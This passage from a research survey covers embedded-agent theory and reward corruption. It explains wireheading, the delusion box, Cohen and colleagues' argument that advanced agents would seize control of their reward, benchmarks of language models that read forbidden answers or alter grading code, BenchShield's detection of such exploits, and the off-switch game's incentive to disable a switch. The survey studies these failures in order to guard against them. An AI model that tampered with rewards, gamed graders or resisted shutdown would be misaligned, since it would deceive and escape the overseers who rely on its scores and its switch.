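Part of the Cartesian boundary also remains. In the definition of a game, each player's action comes from its policy at every step, whatever has happened before. The game may contain an exact copy of the player, or a machine that predicts it, but no event in the game can damage the policy. The oracle also fills in the missing probability that Martin and colleagues interpret as the probability of death, so every hypothesis of a reflective agent implies that another percept will follow.

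### Agents that predict their own next move

The term behind the anvil problem is max(a₂), AIXI's assumption that it will choose well at the next step. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, define an agent that replaces this term with a forecast. Self-AIXI has a second collection of hypotheses, about its own policy, and learns from its record of actions which of them fits. With two steps to go, the agents compare actions as follows, where ζ is Self-AIXI's forecast of its own behaviour:

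AIXI: max(a₁) Σ(e₁) max(a₂) Σ(e₂) (r₁ + r₂) × ξ(e₁e₂ | a₁a₂)

Self-AIXI: max(a₁) Σ(e₁) Σ(a₂) ζ(a₂ | a₁e₁) Σ(e₂) (r₁ + r₂) × ξ(e₁e₂ | a₁a₂)

Catt and colleagues designed Self-AIXI to reduce the computation needed for planning. AIXI plans its entire future again at every step, while Self-AIXI looks one step ahead and relies on predictions of its own actions after that. In their experiments, a small approximation of Self-AIXI did better than a comparable approximation of AIXI in three environments and equally well in two.

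Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 and stop, or open a box containing two buttons. One button gives a reward of 3 and the other gives nothing, and the agent knows which is which. AIXI opens the box because it assumes it will press the better button. Self-AIXI instead forecasts its own choice. If it forecasts only a 0.2 probability of pressing the better button, its expected reward from opening the box is 0.6, so it takes the 1. If it had opened the box, it would have pressed the better button, because at that point it picks the better action. But it never opens the box, so it never discovers that its forecast was too low.

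Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected reward converges to AIXI's under two conditions. One, which they call being "sensible off-policy", requires roughly that the agent would not do much worse after an action it avoids than after the actions it takes, which excludes cases like the box. They conjecture that Self-AIXI satisfies this condition. Wyeth and colleagues point out that nobody has shown this for any choice of hypotheses, and consider the condition slightly unnatural.

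The proof also requires that Self-AIXI's own policy be among the policies it considers, which is the realizability assumption applied to the agent itself. Catt and colleagues note that one can add a weighted average of hypotheses to the collection it averages without changing the average. Adding the agent's best policy, however, changes the forecast and so may change which policy is best. Wyeth and colleagues used a reflective oracle to supply a suitable class, so Self-AIXI now meets this condition, provided one assumes the oracle.

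It is unclear whether Self-AIXI would avoid the anvil. Its formula can express the correct forecast that its actions will be garbage after a loud crash and a black camera image. But it learns to predict its actions from its past ones, and none of those came after an anvil fell on it. The convergence theorem is not reassuring either, because it measures success by AIXI's expected reward, which is calculated as if AIXI will keep choosing well after the anvil falls.

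*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) goes much further and describes several degrees of embedding. In the most extreme, the agent is just a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. An anvil can be represented as any process that overwrites those bits. The model has no protected channels and does not guarantee that the agent will still exist at the next step, so a theorem has very little to rely on that stays fixed. Wyeth and Hutter agree that the model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little.

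Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself apart from its beliefs about the world. Joint AIXI combines them, but its learning guarantee then fails against an adversary. In November 2025, Meulemans and colleagues published a framework meant to combine them and keep the guarantee. Its hypotheses are "universes", which include both the agent's policy and its environment. The agent predicts both percepts and actions with the Reflective Universal Inductor, an alternative to the reflective oracle. The agent can reason consistently about universes in which other agents use the same inductor. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the inductor exists, and that the class of universes, which includes all the computable ones, contains a grain of truth.

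Combining the beliefs changes what the agent does. Suppose two copies of an agent play one round of the prisoner's dilemma. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent that treats its own choice as independent of its copy's choice defects, because it gets more by defecting whatever the copy does. An agent that believes its copy will make the same choice with probability q expects 3q from cooperating and q + 5(1 − q) from defecting. It cooperates if q is greater than 5/7, or about 0.71, so it cooperates with an exact copy, for which q is 1.

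An agent can also have grounds to expect such similarity before it has observed anything. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, so a prior that favours simplicity gives the first a higher probability. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under such a prior the agent's policy always carries some information about the rest of the universe, but this does not guarantee that q is above 5/7.

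Their agents converge to what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent acts optimally given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the other agents are to it. Those beliefs may be mistaken. Reaching an equilibrium that reflects the true similarities requires further conditions. The agents are still idealised, with unlimited computing power.

Wyeth and colleagues' players converge to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing only her own strategy. In a single round between two copies, the only such equilibrium is for both to defect. So whether a theory of embedded agents predicts cooperation between copies depends on whether the agents' beliefs about themselves are separate from their beliefs about the world. A modeller can easily make this assumption without noticing, by writing the prior as a product of two terms.

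### Learning without a true hypothesis

These repairs, apart from Orseau and Ring's, work by finding a class of hypotheses that contains the truth. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, allows a hypothesis to describe the world only partially, and a partial description may be true even if an exact one is out of reach. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, argue that no agent inside the physical world can describe it exactly, since the world's computations far exceed the agent's.

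In their framework, a model assigns each action a set of probability distributions over what the agent will observe. The environment may pick any distribution in the set each round, and its pick may depend on what the agent has done before. The model is true as long as the environment stays within the set.

The can-collecting robot had no true hypothesis about a battery that dies in the cold. Suppose its model is now "the battery survives a low-charge search with a probability somewhere between 0 and 0.9". This model is true however the temperature changes, as long as the survival probability never exceeds 0.9. A search earns 2 if the battery survives and −3 if it dies, and waiting earns 1. Under the worst distribution in the set, the battery always dies and searching earns −3. The robot chooses the action with the best worst case, so it waits for a guaranteed 1.

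Appel and Kosoy measure regret against this kind of guarantee. The value of a model is the highest expected reward that any action secures against the worst distribution in its set. Over T rounds,

regret = T × (value of the model) − (expected total reward),

for the worst environment that fits the model. An agent that starts with many models tries to keep its regret low against every true one. Suppose the robot also considers the narrower model "the battery survives with a probability of at least 0.9", which is true if the office is always warm. Searching then earns at least 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.5, so a robot with low regret must earn about 1.5 a round or more in a warm office. It can therefore do better than its most cautious model, if a bolder one is true.

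For a standard kind of reinforcement learning problem with finitely many states, Appel and Kosoy prove a bound on regret that grows roughly as the square root of the number of episodes. With a hundred times as many episodes, the bound on average regret per episode falls to a tenth of its value, while the best earlier bound falls only to about a fifth. Their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and whether an efficient one can achieve the same bound is an open question.

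This weakens the realizability assumption but doesn't remove it, because at least one of the agent's models must still be true. Including a model that allows everything easily meets this requirement, but such a model provides no guarantees. In the earlier choice between a good door and a bad one, a model on which either door might be the bad one has a value of 0, so no policy has any regret against it. The impossibility result no longer applies, but only because we have lowered the standard, and the agent is no better at choosing doors.

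Appel and Kosoy chose a weaker benchmark than the best policy in hindsight because, measured against that policy, regret in some problems of this kind grows exponentially with the length of an episode.

### Planning for the worst, consistently

An agent that prepares for the worst case can easily contradict its own plans. Suppose it considers two possible worlds, A and B, without assigning them probabilities. In either world, a light turns red or green with equal probability. After green, the agent gets 0 in A and 8 in B. After red, it can bet, which yields 4 in A and 0 in B, or pass, which yields 1 in both.

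Before the light changes, a plan to bet is worth 2 in A and 4 in B, so its worst case is 2. A plan to pass is worth 0.5 in A and 4.5 in B, so its worst case is 0.5, and the agent plans to bet. If the light then turns red and the agent simply discards the green branch, the worst case is now 0 for betting and 1 for passing. The agent switches to passing, even though its original plan already took the possibility of a red light into account.

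In the infra-Bayesian framework, each distribution carries an extra number. The update prevents this reversal by adding to that number the reward that the distribution assigned to the branches that did not happen. In the example, the number is 4 for B (half of 8) and 0 for A. Betting is then still worth 2 at worst and passing 0.5, so the agent sticks to its plan. If the agent has only one distribution, the rule reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating.

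In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Azam and colleagues (2026) built what they describe as the first working agent of this kind. In their main experiment, the agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machine arms that pay out with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. The better arm also has some chance of losing the agent 1,000 points in a "risky" world, but not in a "safe" one. The infra-Bayesian agent prepares for the worse of the two worlds without assigning a probability to either. The Bayesian agents in the table start with a definite probability of being in a risky world and pick the arm with the higher expected reward.

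| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent does as well as a Bayesian with the right prior when most worlds are risky, and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. When most worlds are safe, its caution lowers its reward. The arms differ by 0.4 per pull, so a regret of 39.6 amounts to 99 pulls of the worse arm.

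This experiment tests a wrong prior, which is a milder problem than a missing hypothesis. Every agent considered the risky world possible, but the Bayesian that did badly gave it too little weight. The experiment does not show what happens when no agent has considered that kind of trap, which is the situation an embedded agent usually faces. Aryal and colleagues also study only small problems in which the agent's actions do not change the state of the world, and they report that regret still grows in proportion to time.

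They also tried Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts money in a closed box only if it expects the agent not to take a second, open box as well. In their version, the closed box contains 10 or nothing and the open box contains 1. The environment responds to the agent's policy and not only to its actions, which the standard model does not allow. If the predictor is right nine times in ten, taking only the closed box yields 9 on average and taking both yields 2. The agent follows the best policy, taking only the closed box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 0.55. However, it did not have to learn anything, because the programmers had given it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy.

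Appel and Kosoy's framework also keeps the boundary between agent and environment. In every round, the agent picks from a fixed set of actions and calculates its reward from its action and observation using a known formula. The sets of distributions can represent a great deal of ignorance about the environment, but the model still does not include a blow to the agent's processor.

Kosoy tried to remove the boundary with infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory she published in 2021. Its hypotheses describe the physical world and the results of computations, without singling out any part of the world as the agent's input. The agent exists wherever the physical world runs its program, so a world in which an anvil stops that program is an ordinary hypothesis. Wyeth and Hutter leave the theory out of their comparison because it differs so much from AIXI. None of the theorems about joint AIXI, reflective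 oracles or Self-AIXI automatically applies to it.

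## Reward that can be corrupted: learning when the signal is part of the world

The repairs to AIXI change what an agent can believe about the world and about itself, but under nearly all of them the agent still tries to maximise whatever reward signal it receives.

The standard model, a Markov decision process, includes a reward function R that gives a number for each state. The can-collecting robot's actions can change the state but not R. A tampered counter is at most one more state, to which R gives whatever number the counter shows, so the model cannot represent the inflated count as a failure.

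*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) points out that a real agent with a wide enough range of actions could tamper with whatever produces its reward. A game-playing program, for example, might tamper with the sensor that counts the score. The danger is greater when a person gives the rewards, because the agent then has an incentive to coerce or harm her. Researchers call such tampering wireheading. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats it as a special case of reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the intended task. In ordinary reward hacking, the reward function works as designed but is a poor proxy for the designers' goal, whereas in wireheading the agent interferes with the measurement of reward.

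*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of AIXI-like agents, includes a small grid with one unusual tile. An agent that steps on it can replace every later reward with the largest number the program can safely store, about 10¹⁶. An agent earns far less without tampering with its reward, so stepping on the tile is rational for a reward maximiser.

### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) turns this point into a general argument by placing a device, the delusion box, between the world and the senses of an agent modelled on AIXI. Each of the agent's actions has two parts. The first is an ordinary action, for which the world returns an observation, and the second is a program, which the box runs on that observation before passing the result to the agent. At first the program copies the observation unchanged, but the agent can replace it with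 any other program, including one that always outputs the maximum reward of 1.

Ring and Orseau compared four agents that differ only in what they maximise:

- The reinforcement-learning agent maximises the reward in its observations. It programs the box to report 1 forever.
- The goal-seeking agent wants its observations to show, once, that it has reached some goal. It uses the box to produce those observations if this is quicker than reaching the goal.
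- The prediction-seeking agent wants to predict its next observation correctly. It programs the box to output something easy to predict.
- The knowledge-seeking agent wants to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible. It does not keep using the box, because the output of its own program teaches it nothing about the more complicated world behind.

A short calculation shows when the first agent gives in. Let P be the probability it assigns to the existence of a box, and let r be the reward per step it expects if there is a box and it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least P × 1 per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most P × r + (1 − P) × 1, which generously assumes a perfect reward if there is no box. The first value exceeds the second when

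P > 1 / (2 − r).

An agent that earns 0.5 honestly therefore uses the box by the time it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists. For an agent that earns 0.9 honestly, the threshold is 91 percent. Higher honest earnings delay the switch but do not prevent it if the agent can become sure enough.

Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" supported by "arguments" because not all of them have rigorous proofs. For example, their result about the knowledge-seeking agent applies to a version that already knows its environment. They expect, but don't prove, that the learning version would behave similarly.

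In a second set-up, the world can also read and overwrite the agent's program, so the agent can suffer the kind of damage that AIXI could not represent. Ring and Orseau consider a simple case in which the only possible replacement is a "simpleton" program that always acts the same way and sets the box to report 0. The original program can give itself a reward of 1 for as long as it exists, and gets 0 once it is replaced. Maximising reward is then the same as staying intact, so the best reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. Even while receiving the maximum reward, it would have to deal with anything that might overwrite it. The result assumes that the box can falsify the reward while letting the rest of the agent's information through, and that an infinitely fast device outside the world runs the program, so part of the Cartesian boundary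 remains.

In these arguments, tampering is the best policy. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) describes the reverse case. Its learning agents received a bounded internal reward for relieving their needs, and they ended their episodes with those needs relieved and the task unsolved, even though solving it was optimal at every setting the experimenters checked. A proof that tampering is suboptimal would therefore not rule it out in an agent that learns imperfectly.

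### True reward and observed reward

To describe tampering as a failure, a model needs a second reward. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, added one to the Markov decision process and called the result a corrupt reward Markov decision process. Each state s has a true reward between 0 and 1, which is what the designers want the agent to obtain. It also has a corruption function Cₛ, which turns the true reward into the number that the agent receives:

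observed reward in s = Cₛ(true reward in s)

Regret is measured in true reward, which the agent never sees directly.

One example is a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. The corruption function C turns every true reward into 1 in the shower and leaves it unchanged everywhere else. Another example is a boat-racing program that went round in circles in a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points while losing every race. The boat's sensors worked, but its score in the lagoon was far above the true reward. C covers wireheading, ordinary reward hacking, bugs and deceived supervisors.

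Everitt and colleagues first proved that the general problem is hopeless. A version with two states shows why. The agent can move freely between A and B, and always observes a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B. Two worlds fit these observations:

| State | Observed reward | True reward, ordinary world | True reward, mirror world |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The corruption function changes nothing in the ordinary world and swaps 0 and 1 in the mirror world. The agent chooses its actions from its observations, which are the same in both worlds, so it must behave the same way in both. Let p be the share of its time it spends in A.

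- In the ordinary world it gets p per step where the best policy gets 1, so its regret is 1 − p.
- In the mirror world it gets 1 − p, so its regret is p.

The larger of these is at least 1/2. The maximum regret in this example is 1, which occurs when a policy always stays in A and the mirror world is the real one. So every policy has a worst-case regret of at least half the maximum.

The general proof applies the same idea to any number of states. It takes any world and makes a mirror world by replacing each true reward x with 1 − x and adjusting the corruption function so that the observations stay the same. Suppose that over t steps the best policy in the original world collects M, the worst collects m, and our agent collects G. In the mirror world our agent collects t − G and the best policy collects t − m. The agent's regret is therefore M − G in the original world and G − m in the mirror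 world. These add up to M − m, so at least one of them is at least half of M − m. The greatest regret any policy can have in the original world is M − m, so choosing the world where M − m is largest gives the theorem.

The arithmetic is the same as for the two doors in the discussion of AIXI, but the cause is different. The agent facing the doors learned the truth one step too late, whereas this agent can go back and forth between A and B forever without learning which of the two worlds it is in, because no observation distinguishes them.

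The theorem depends on the assumption that every reward function and every corruption function is possible. Everitt and colleagues say the result is unsurprising, because under this assumption the observed reward has no connection to the true one. A useful guarantee has to assume some connection. The obvious candidate is that the two rewards never differ by more than a small amount, but this fails in every example they give, including the shower, where the observed reward is 1 and the true reward is 0.

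They instead assumed that some states are safe, meaning that the designers have made sure no corruption occurs there, for instance when the robot is back in the laboratory. They also assumed that at most q of the remaining "risky" states are corrupt.

### Treating the reward as evidence

A natural repair is to build an agent that starts with a prior over possible worlds, uses the observed reward as evidence about which one it is in, and maximises the expected true reward rather than the observed one. Such an agent would avoid the shower if it concluded that the reading there was false.

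Everitt and colleagues proved that this agent can do as badly as one that maximises the observed reward, even under assumptions that make the problem easier. They assume that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that high true rewards are common, with at least half the risky states worth 1/2 or more, at least three-quarters worth 1/4 or more, and so on.

Suppose there are ten risky states with observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and at most two of them are corrupt. The safe states all have a true reward of 0.1. After visiting every state, the agent settles on the one with the highest expected true reward, say the state with an observed reward of 1. But the same observations could come from a world in which that state's true reward is 0.1 and the state with an observed reward of 0.1 has a true reward of 1. Only those two states are corrupt, which is within the limit.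 In that world, the agent stays in the bad state forever and loses 0.9 per step. With n risky states the loss is 1 − 1/n, which approaches the maximum as n grows.

A more suspicious prior would not help. An agent that distrusted readings of 1 would settle on some other state, and in some permitted world that state would be the bad one. The proof requires only that the prior makes the agent prefer one state to all the others, which almost every prior does. However, this is a worst-case result. It rules out a guarantee that holds in every permitted world, but the agent may consider the bad world very unlikely, and it may be right.

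### Feedback about other states

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns the reward of a state only by being in it. A robot therefore cannot check the reward it observes in the shower against information from any other state. In the alternative, which Everitt and colleagues call decoupled feedback, the agent may receive an evaluation of one state while in another. For example, a robot in the kitchen could ask a person whether standing in the shower is a good idea.

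Suppose that at most one of the states A and B is corrupt. An ordinary agent reads 1 for A while in A, and 0 for B while in B. Three possibilities remain: both readings are right, A is corrupt and both states are worth 0, or B is corrupt and both are worth 1. Now suppose the agent also receives an evaluation of B while in A and of A while in B, and the feedback in both states is that A is worth 1 and B is worth 0. This could be false only if both states corrupted the feedback, and at most one does, so the agent knows the true rewards.

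The general theorem requires that the agent can reach every state and can observe each state's reward from either at least one safe state or more than 2q states, where q is the maximum number of corrupt states. In the second case, the agent takes a majority vote. If up to three states are corrupt, it needs observations from seven, because at most three can be wrong and at least four will agree on the true reward. Under these conditions, some policy learns all the true rewards in finite expected time, and the regret per step of the Bayesian agent that failed before now shrinks to zero.

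Everitt and colleagues think two proposed methods could meet these conditions. In one, the agent learns values from stories, which can describe any situation and reach the agent almost anywhere. In the other, a supervisor carefully evaluates situations when the agent is back in the laboratory.

Everitt and colleagues are less hopeful about cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot infers what a human wants by watching what she does. Some researchers had argued that such a robot has no motive to corrupt its evidence, because it uses the evidence only to learn what she wants. Everitt and colleagues constructed a counterexample. The robot can learn about the human's preferences only in one of two states, and in that state it always perceives her as trying to stay there. Either she prefers that state or the robot misperceives her, and both explanations predict the same observations.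 If the robot considers misperception less likely, it stays there for good, which is the worst it can do if she prefers the other state. This example is more contrived than the shower example, and Everitt and colleagues accept that these robots may be less vulnerable than ordinary reinforcement learners.

Decoupled feedback works only if the corruption depends on where the agent is and not on what the feedback is about. This is plausible for a reward sensor that short-circuits in the shower, but less plausible for a supervisor with a blind spot, who will misjudge the same situation wherever the agent is when it asks. The agent then gets the same wrong answer from every location, so a majority vote also returns that answer.

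### Choosing at random among good options

If richer feedback is unavailable, the designers can make the agent optimise less hard. With quantilisation, an idea that Everitt and colleagues took from Jessica Taylor, the agent chooses at random from the good options instead of choosing the best one. In their simple version, the agent visits every state, picks one at random from those whose observed reward is at least some threshold δ, and stays there.

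Suppose there are 1,000 states, of which one is corrupt, and high rewards are common in the sense described above. The theorem sets δ at 1 − √(1/1000), or about 0.968. At least 3.2 percent of the states, or about 32, then pass the threshold. The agent picks the corrupt one with a probability of at most about 3.2 percent, and otherwise gets a true reward of at least 0.968. Its average is therefore at least 0.968 × 0.968, or about 0.94, which means a regret of about 0.06 per step at most. For q corrupt states out of N, the general bound is

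regret per step ≤ 1 − (1 − √(q/N))².

Under the same conditions, both Bayesian agents could have a regret close to 1. Randomness helps because corrupt states tend to be the ones a maximiser seeks out, and it would be pointless if those states were scattered at random.

The guarantee requires many more good states than corrupt ones, and a small experiment by Everitt and colleagues shows how much this matters. Their grid had one corrupt tile, which showed a reward of 1 but was actually worth 0, and one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9 each. Empty tiles were worth 0.1.

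| Agent | True reward, 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Q-learning's observed reward was about 0.92 throughout, so it looked successful to anyone watching only the signal. The quantiliser did much better with several goal tiles. With one goal tile and the high threshold, it did little better than Q-learning and scored well below the 0.45 that an even choice between the goal and the corrupt tile would have given. Its results varied widely between runs because each run depends on a random pick.

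The simple quantiliser must be able to stay in one state, which a robot performing a task usually cannot do. Everitt and colleagues defined a general version that chooses among policies, but its guarantee is often much weaker, and they describe it as unsuitable for practical use.

Both repairs also assume, less visibly, that the corruption function never changes. Everitt and colleagues list this as an open problem and say they do not cover the delusion box. If we try to cover it by adding the sensor's condition to each state's description, every situation appears twice, once with the sensor intact and once with it broken, and about half of all states are corrupt. A majority vote would then need more viewpoints than there are states, and the bound on the quantiliser's regret rises to 0.91. Only the safe states can still help, and only if returning to the laboratory undoes whatever the agent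 has done to its sensor.

### The message and what it refers to

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent would try to tamper with its reward. Suppose the operators type a number into a computer whenever they are pleased with the agent, and the computer passes the number on as reward. The agent could infer that reward depends on how satisfied the operators are, or that it depends on the number someone types. Both hypotheses fit its experience equally well, because they predict the same rewards until somebody interferes with the keyboard.

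Unlike the inhabitants of the two mirror worlds, this agent can run a test. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) explains why a Bayesian agent would benefit from running one. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that honest work earns 0.8 per step on either hypothesis. Taking over the keyboard earns 1 per step on the keyboard hypothesis, which the agent considers 10 percent likely, and 0 on the satisfaction hypothesis. A one-step test has an expected reward of 0.1, which is 0.7 less than honest work. Afterwards, the agent does whatever has proved better, and expects 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82 per step instead of 0.8. The test therefore raises the total expected reward if more than 36 steps remain, including the test itself.

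In a real machine, the test can only confirm the keyboard hypothesis, because the number does pass through the keyboard and an agent that controls the keyboard receives its maximum reward. More generally, Cohen and colleagues argue that no observation can refute the idea that what mattered was sending the reward.

They present this as an argument from a few assumptions about advanced agents, and not as a theorem. The conclusion needs at least these:

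- The agent's hypotheses are rich enough to include the keyboard one.
- The agent does not start with a strong bias towards the satisfaction hypothesis.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty and recognises the value of a test.
- Testing costs little.
- Its actions are varied enough that some sequence of them would give it control of its reward.
- If people try to stop it, it is likely to win.

In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and his co-authors concluded that humanity would probably not survive the deployment of a sufficiently advanced reinforcement-learning agent.

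Critics object to the premise that such an agent pursues reward. Hear This Idea's interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* discusses this objection alongside an analogy to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had many descendants, yet people want food, company and status, and many use contraception. Training could similarly select for behaviour that earned reward in the past without producing an agent that wants reward. The reply is that the agent's ultimate motive does not matter. If it adjusts its idea of success according to the rewards it observes, and then pursues success, it will face the same two hypotheses. This reply is strong for an agent that keeps learning from reward while it works, but weaker for a system whose training has finished, because such a system may never again revise its idea of success in response to reward.

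The assumption about how much reward the agent loses by testing is also open to dispute. Suppose that, if the satisfaction hypothesis is true, the operators end all rewards after a single attempt. Testing then yields an expected 0.1 per step against 0.8 for honest work, so the agent should leave the keyboard alone unless it considers the keyboard hypothesis at least 80 percent likely. This deters the agent only if it believes the operators would find out. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?*, a popular summary, grants that the assumption about the variety of actions fails for simple systems with restricted actions, but argues that internet access makes many complicated actions possible.

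*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns* proposes a remedy that leaves the ambiguity unresolved. Its agent values each policy by the worst result among the hypotheses it takes seriously, much like the infra-Bayesian robot that waits for its guaranteed reward. In the example, the worst-case value is 0.8 for honest work and 0 for taking over the keyboard, so the agent never runs the test. This works only if the agent takes the satisfaction hypothesis seriously, which is another realizability assumption.

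### Measured reward hacking in 2025 and 2026

Many of today's AI agents are language models that can run commands and edit files. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program grades. The grade is the observed reward, and the true reward depends on how well the agent does the intended work.

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, measured how often 13 such models take a shortcut when an honest solution is available. The models worked on multi-step tasks such as processing data or speeding up a program. Thaman logged their actions and counted a run as an exploit if, for example, the model used answers it was not supposed to read, invented the results of a step it had skipped, or altered the code that measured its performance. Thaman also tested harder variants, in which the honest solution took more work but the same shortcuts were available.

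| Model | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

All 13 models had higher rates on the harder tasks, although the small increases for the Claude models are not statistically significant on their own. Quantilisation assumes that good solutions outnumber corrupt ones. This assumption is presumably least safe on hard tasks, where honest solutions take more work and the shortcuts stay the same.

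The clearest evidence about causes comes from the two DeepSeek models, V3 and R1-Zero, which share an architecture and initial training. V3's later training relied mainly on worked examples, and R1-Zero's on reinforcement learning. Thaman treats the gap between them as strong evidence of an association with reinforcement learning, but the comparison does not isolate the cause because their later training also differed in other ways. In longer chains of tasks, exploit rates rose sharply at the fifth step, the first that the model could not check for itself.

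Thaman also tightened the test environment, for example by limiting which files the models could read and protecting the grading code. Averaged over all models and tasks, the exploit rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, and the success rate hardly changed. In the terms of Everitt and colleagues, tightening the environment makes more states safe. Thaman expects diminishing returns as models find subtler exploits, and treats his rates as lower bounds because the logs may miss some exploits.

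These rates are only indirect evidence about the theorems. The theorems describe an agent that is still responding to a corrupt signal, but the models received no reward during the test and their instructions did not mention a score. The benchmark therefore measures habits left over from training. The rates are also limited to 13 models that all came out before 2026.

*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) separates two questions that a single rate combines: whether a task offers a path to an undeserved score, which depends on the corruption function, and whether a particular agent took that path, which depends on the policy. In one task, an agent that solved the problem and an agent that copied leaked answers received the same score. Zheng and colleagues told the two kinds of run apart by recording what happened in the test infrastructure during each run. Their system reached a verdict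 in 87.5 percent of 144 test cases, and 96 percent of those verdicts were correct. A language model that saw only the agent's transcript, the task and the result was right in 36 percent.

They also assembled 456 runs that human annotators had judged, and 314 of these (69 percent) contained reward hacking. The runs were selected from more than 31,000, and some came from attempts to provoke exploits, so the percentage is not an estimate of how often agents cheat.

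BenchShield rests on a formal model of an evaluation, from setting up the task to releasing the score. Zheng and colleagues used a model checker, a program that searches every reachable state of a finite model, to verify that safe configurations avoid six kinds of breach. They state that this validates the model and not the real test system, and they trust the operating system and the container around the agent to enforce the controls they report. They also measured part of the gap between the model and real tasks. In the model, running the grader in a separate environment completely blocks three kinds of breach: the agent sees protected material, undeclared material reaches the grader, or the score comes from an untrusted source. Across these three and a fourth that it only partly blocks in the model, separating the grader removed the exposure in 82 to 95 percent of the affected real tasks.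 For the three fully blocked kinds, they attribute the remaining exposure to simplifications in the model. For instance, the model treats a submitted file as indivisible, whereas a real file can carry undeclared content.

None of the forms of isolation tested helped when the grader accepted a failed run as a success, or when its criterion was too weak to exclude solutions the designers did not want. An agent can exploit a weak criterion while respecting every boundary, so the formal model lists the adequacy of the criterion as a question for review rather than enforcing it.

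## The off-switch game: deferring to a human who chooses rationally

A weak grading criterion passes bad work because its designer failed to specify everything that counts as good. One response is to stop trying to specify it, and instead build a robot to pursue whatever a particular human wants, leave it uncertain about what that is, and give her the final decision. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether such a robot would let her switch it off.

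An ordinary reward maximiser has a reason to resist being switched off. A robot told to fetch coffee cannot do so once it is switched off, so it gains by disabling the switch even if it places no value on its own survival. Nate Soares and colleagues had earlier tried to adjust a robot's utility function so that it would accept being switched off. Their best result was a robot that is indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

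### The robot's three options

The robot has an action in mind. Its value to the human is U, which is negative if the action would harm her. She knows U, and the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and can do one of three things:

- **Act:** it bypasses the human, for instance by disabling the switch, and she gets U.
- **Switch itself off:** she gets 0.
- **Wait:** it tells her what it intends to do. If she presses the switch she gets 0, and if she lets the robot go ahead she gets U.

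The robot's payoff always equals the human's, so it has no separate interests to protect. It can disagree with her only because it knows less about U or because she might choose badly.

Let π(U) be the probability that she lets an action worth U go ahead, and let E[…] stand for the robot's expected value. Waiting is worth E[π(U)U], acting is worth E[U], and switching off is worth 0. The incentive to defer, Δ, is the value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative:

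Δ = E[π(U)U] − max{E[U], 0}

Subtracting the larger of two numbers gives the smaller of the two differences. The difference from acting is E[π(U)U] − E[U], or E[−U(1 − π(U))]. The difference from switching off is E[Uπ(U)]. This gives Equation 1 of the paper:

Δ = min{ E[−U(1 − π(U))], E[Uπ(U)] }

The first term is the harm she prevents by pressing the switch minus the good she prevents. The second term is what the robot achieves with her permission.

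Waiting can benefit the robot only if π varies with U. If the switch left the robot running with the same probability q whatever U was, waiting would be worth q × E[U], which is never more than the larger of E[U] and 0. A robot that models the human as part of its environment, with a fixed probability of pressing the switch, therefore expects no gain from waiting for her.

### Theorem 1 and the value of information

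A rational human lets the action go ahead if U is at least 0 and presses the switch otherwise. The first term of Equation 1 then counts only harmful actions, with the sign of U reversed, and the second counts only beneficial ones, so neither term can be negative. By Theorem 1, Δ is never negative when the human is rational, and it is positive whenever the robot gives some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative, so even a robot that is 99.9 percent sure its action is good would prefer to defer.

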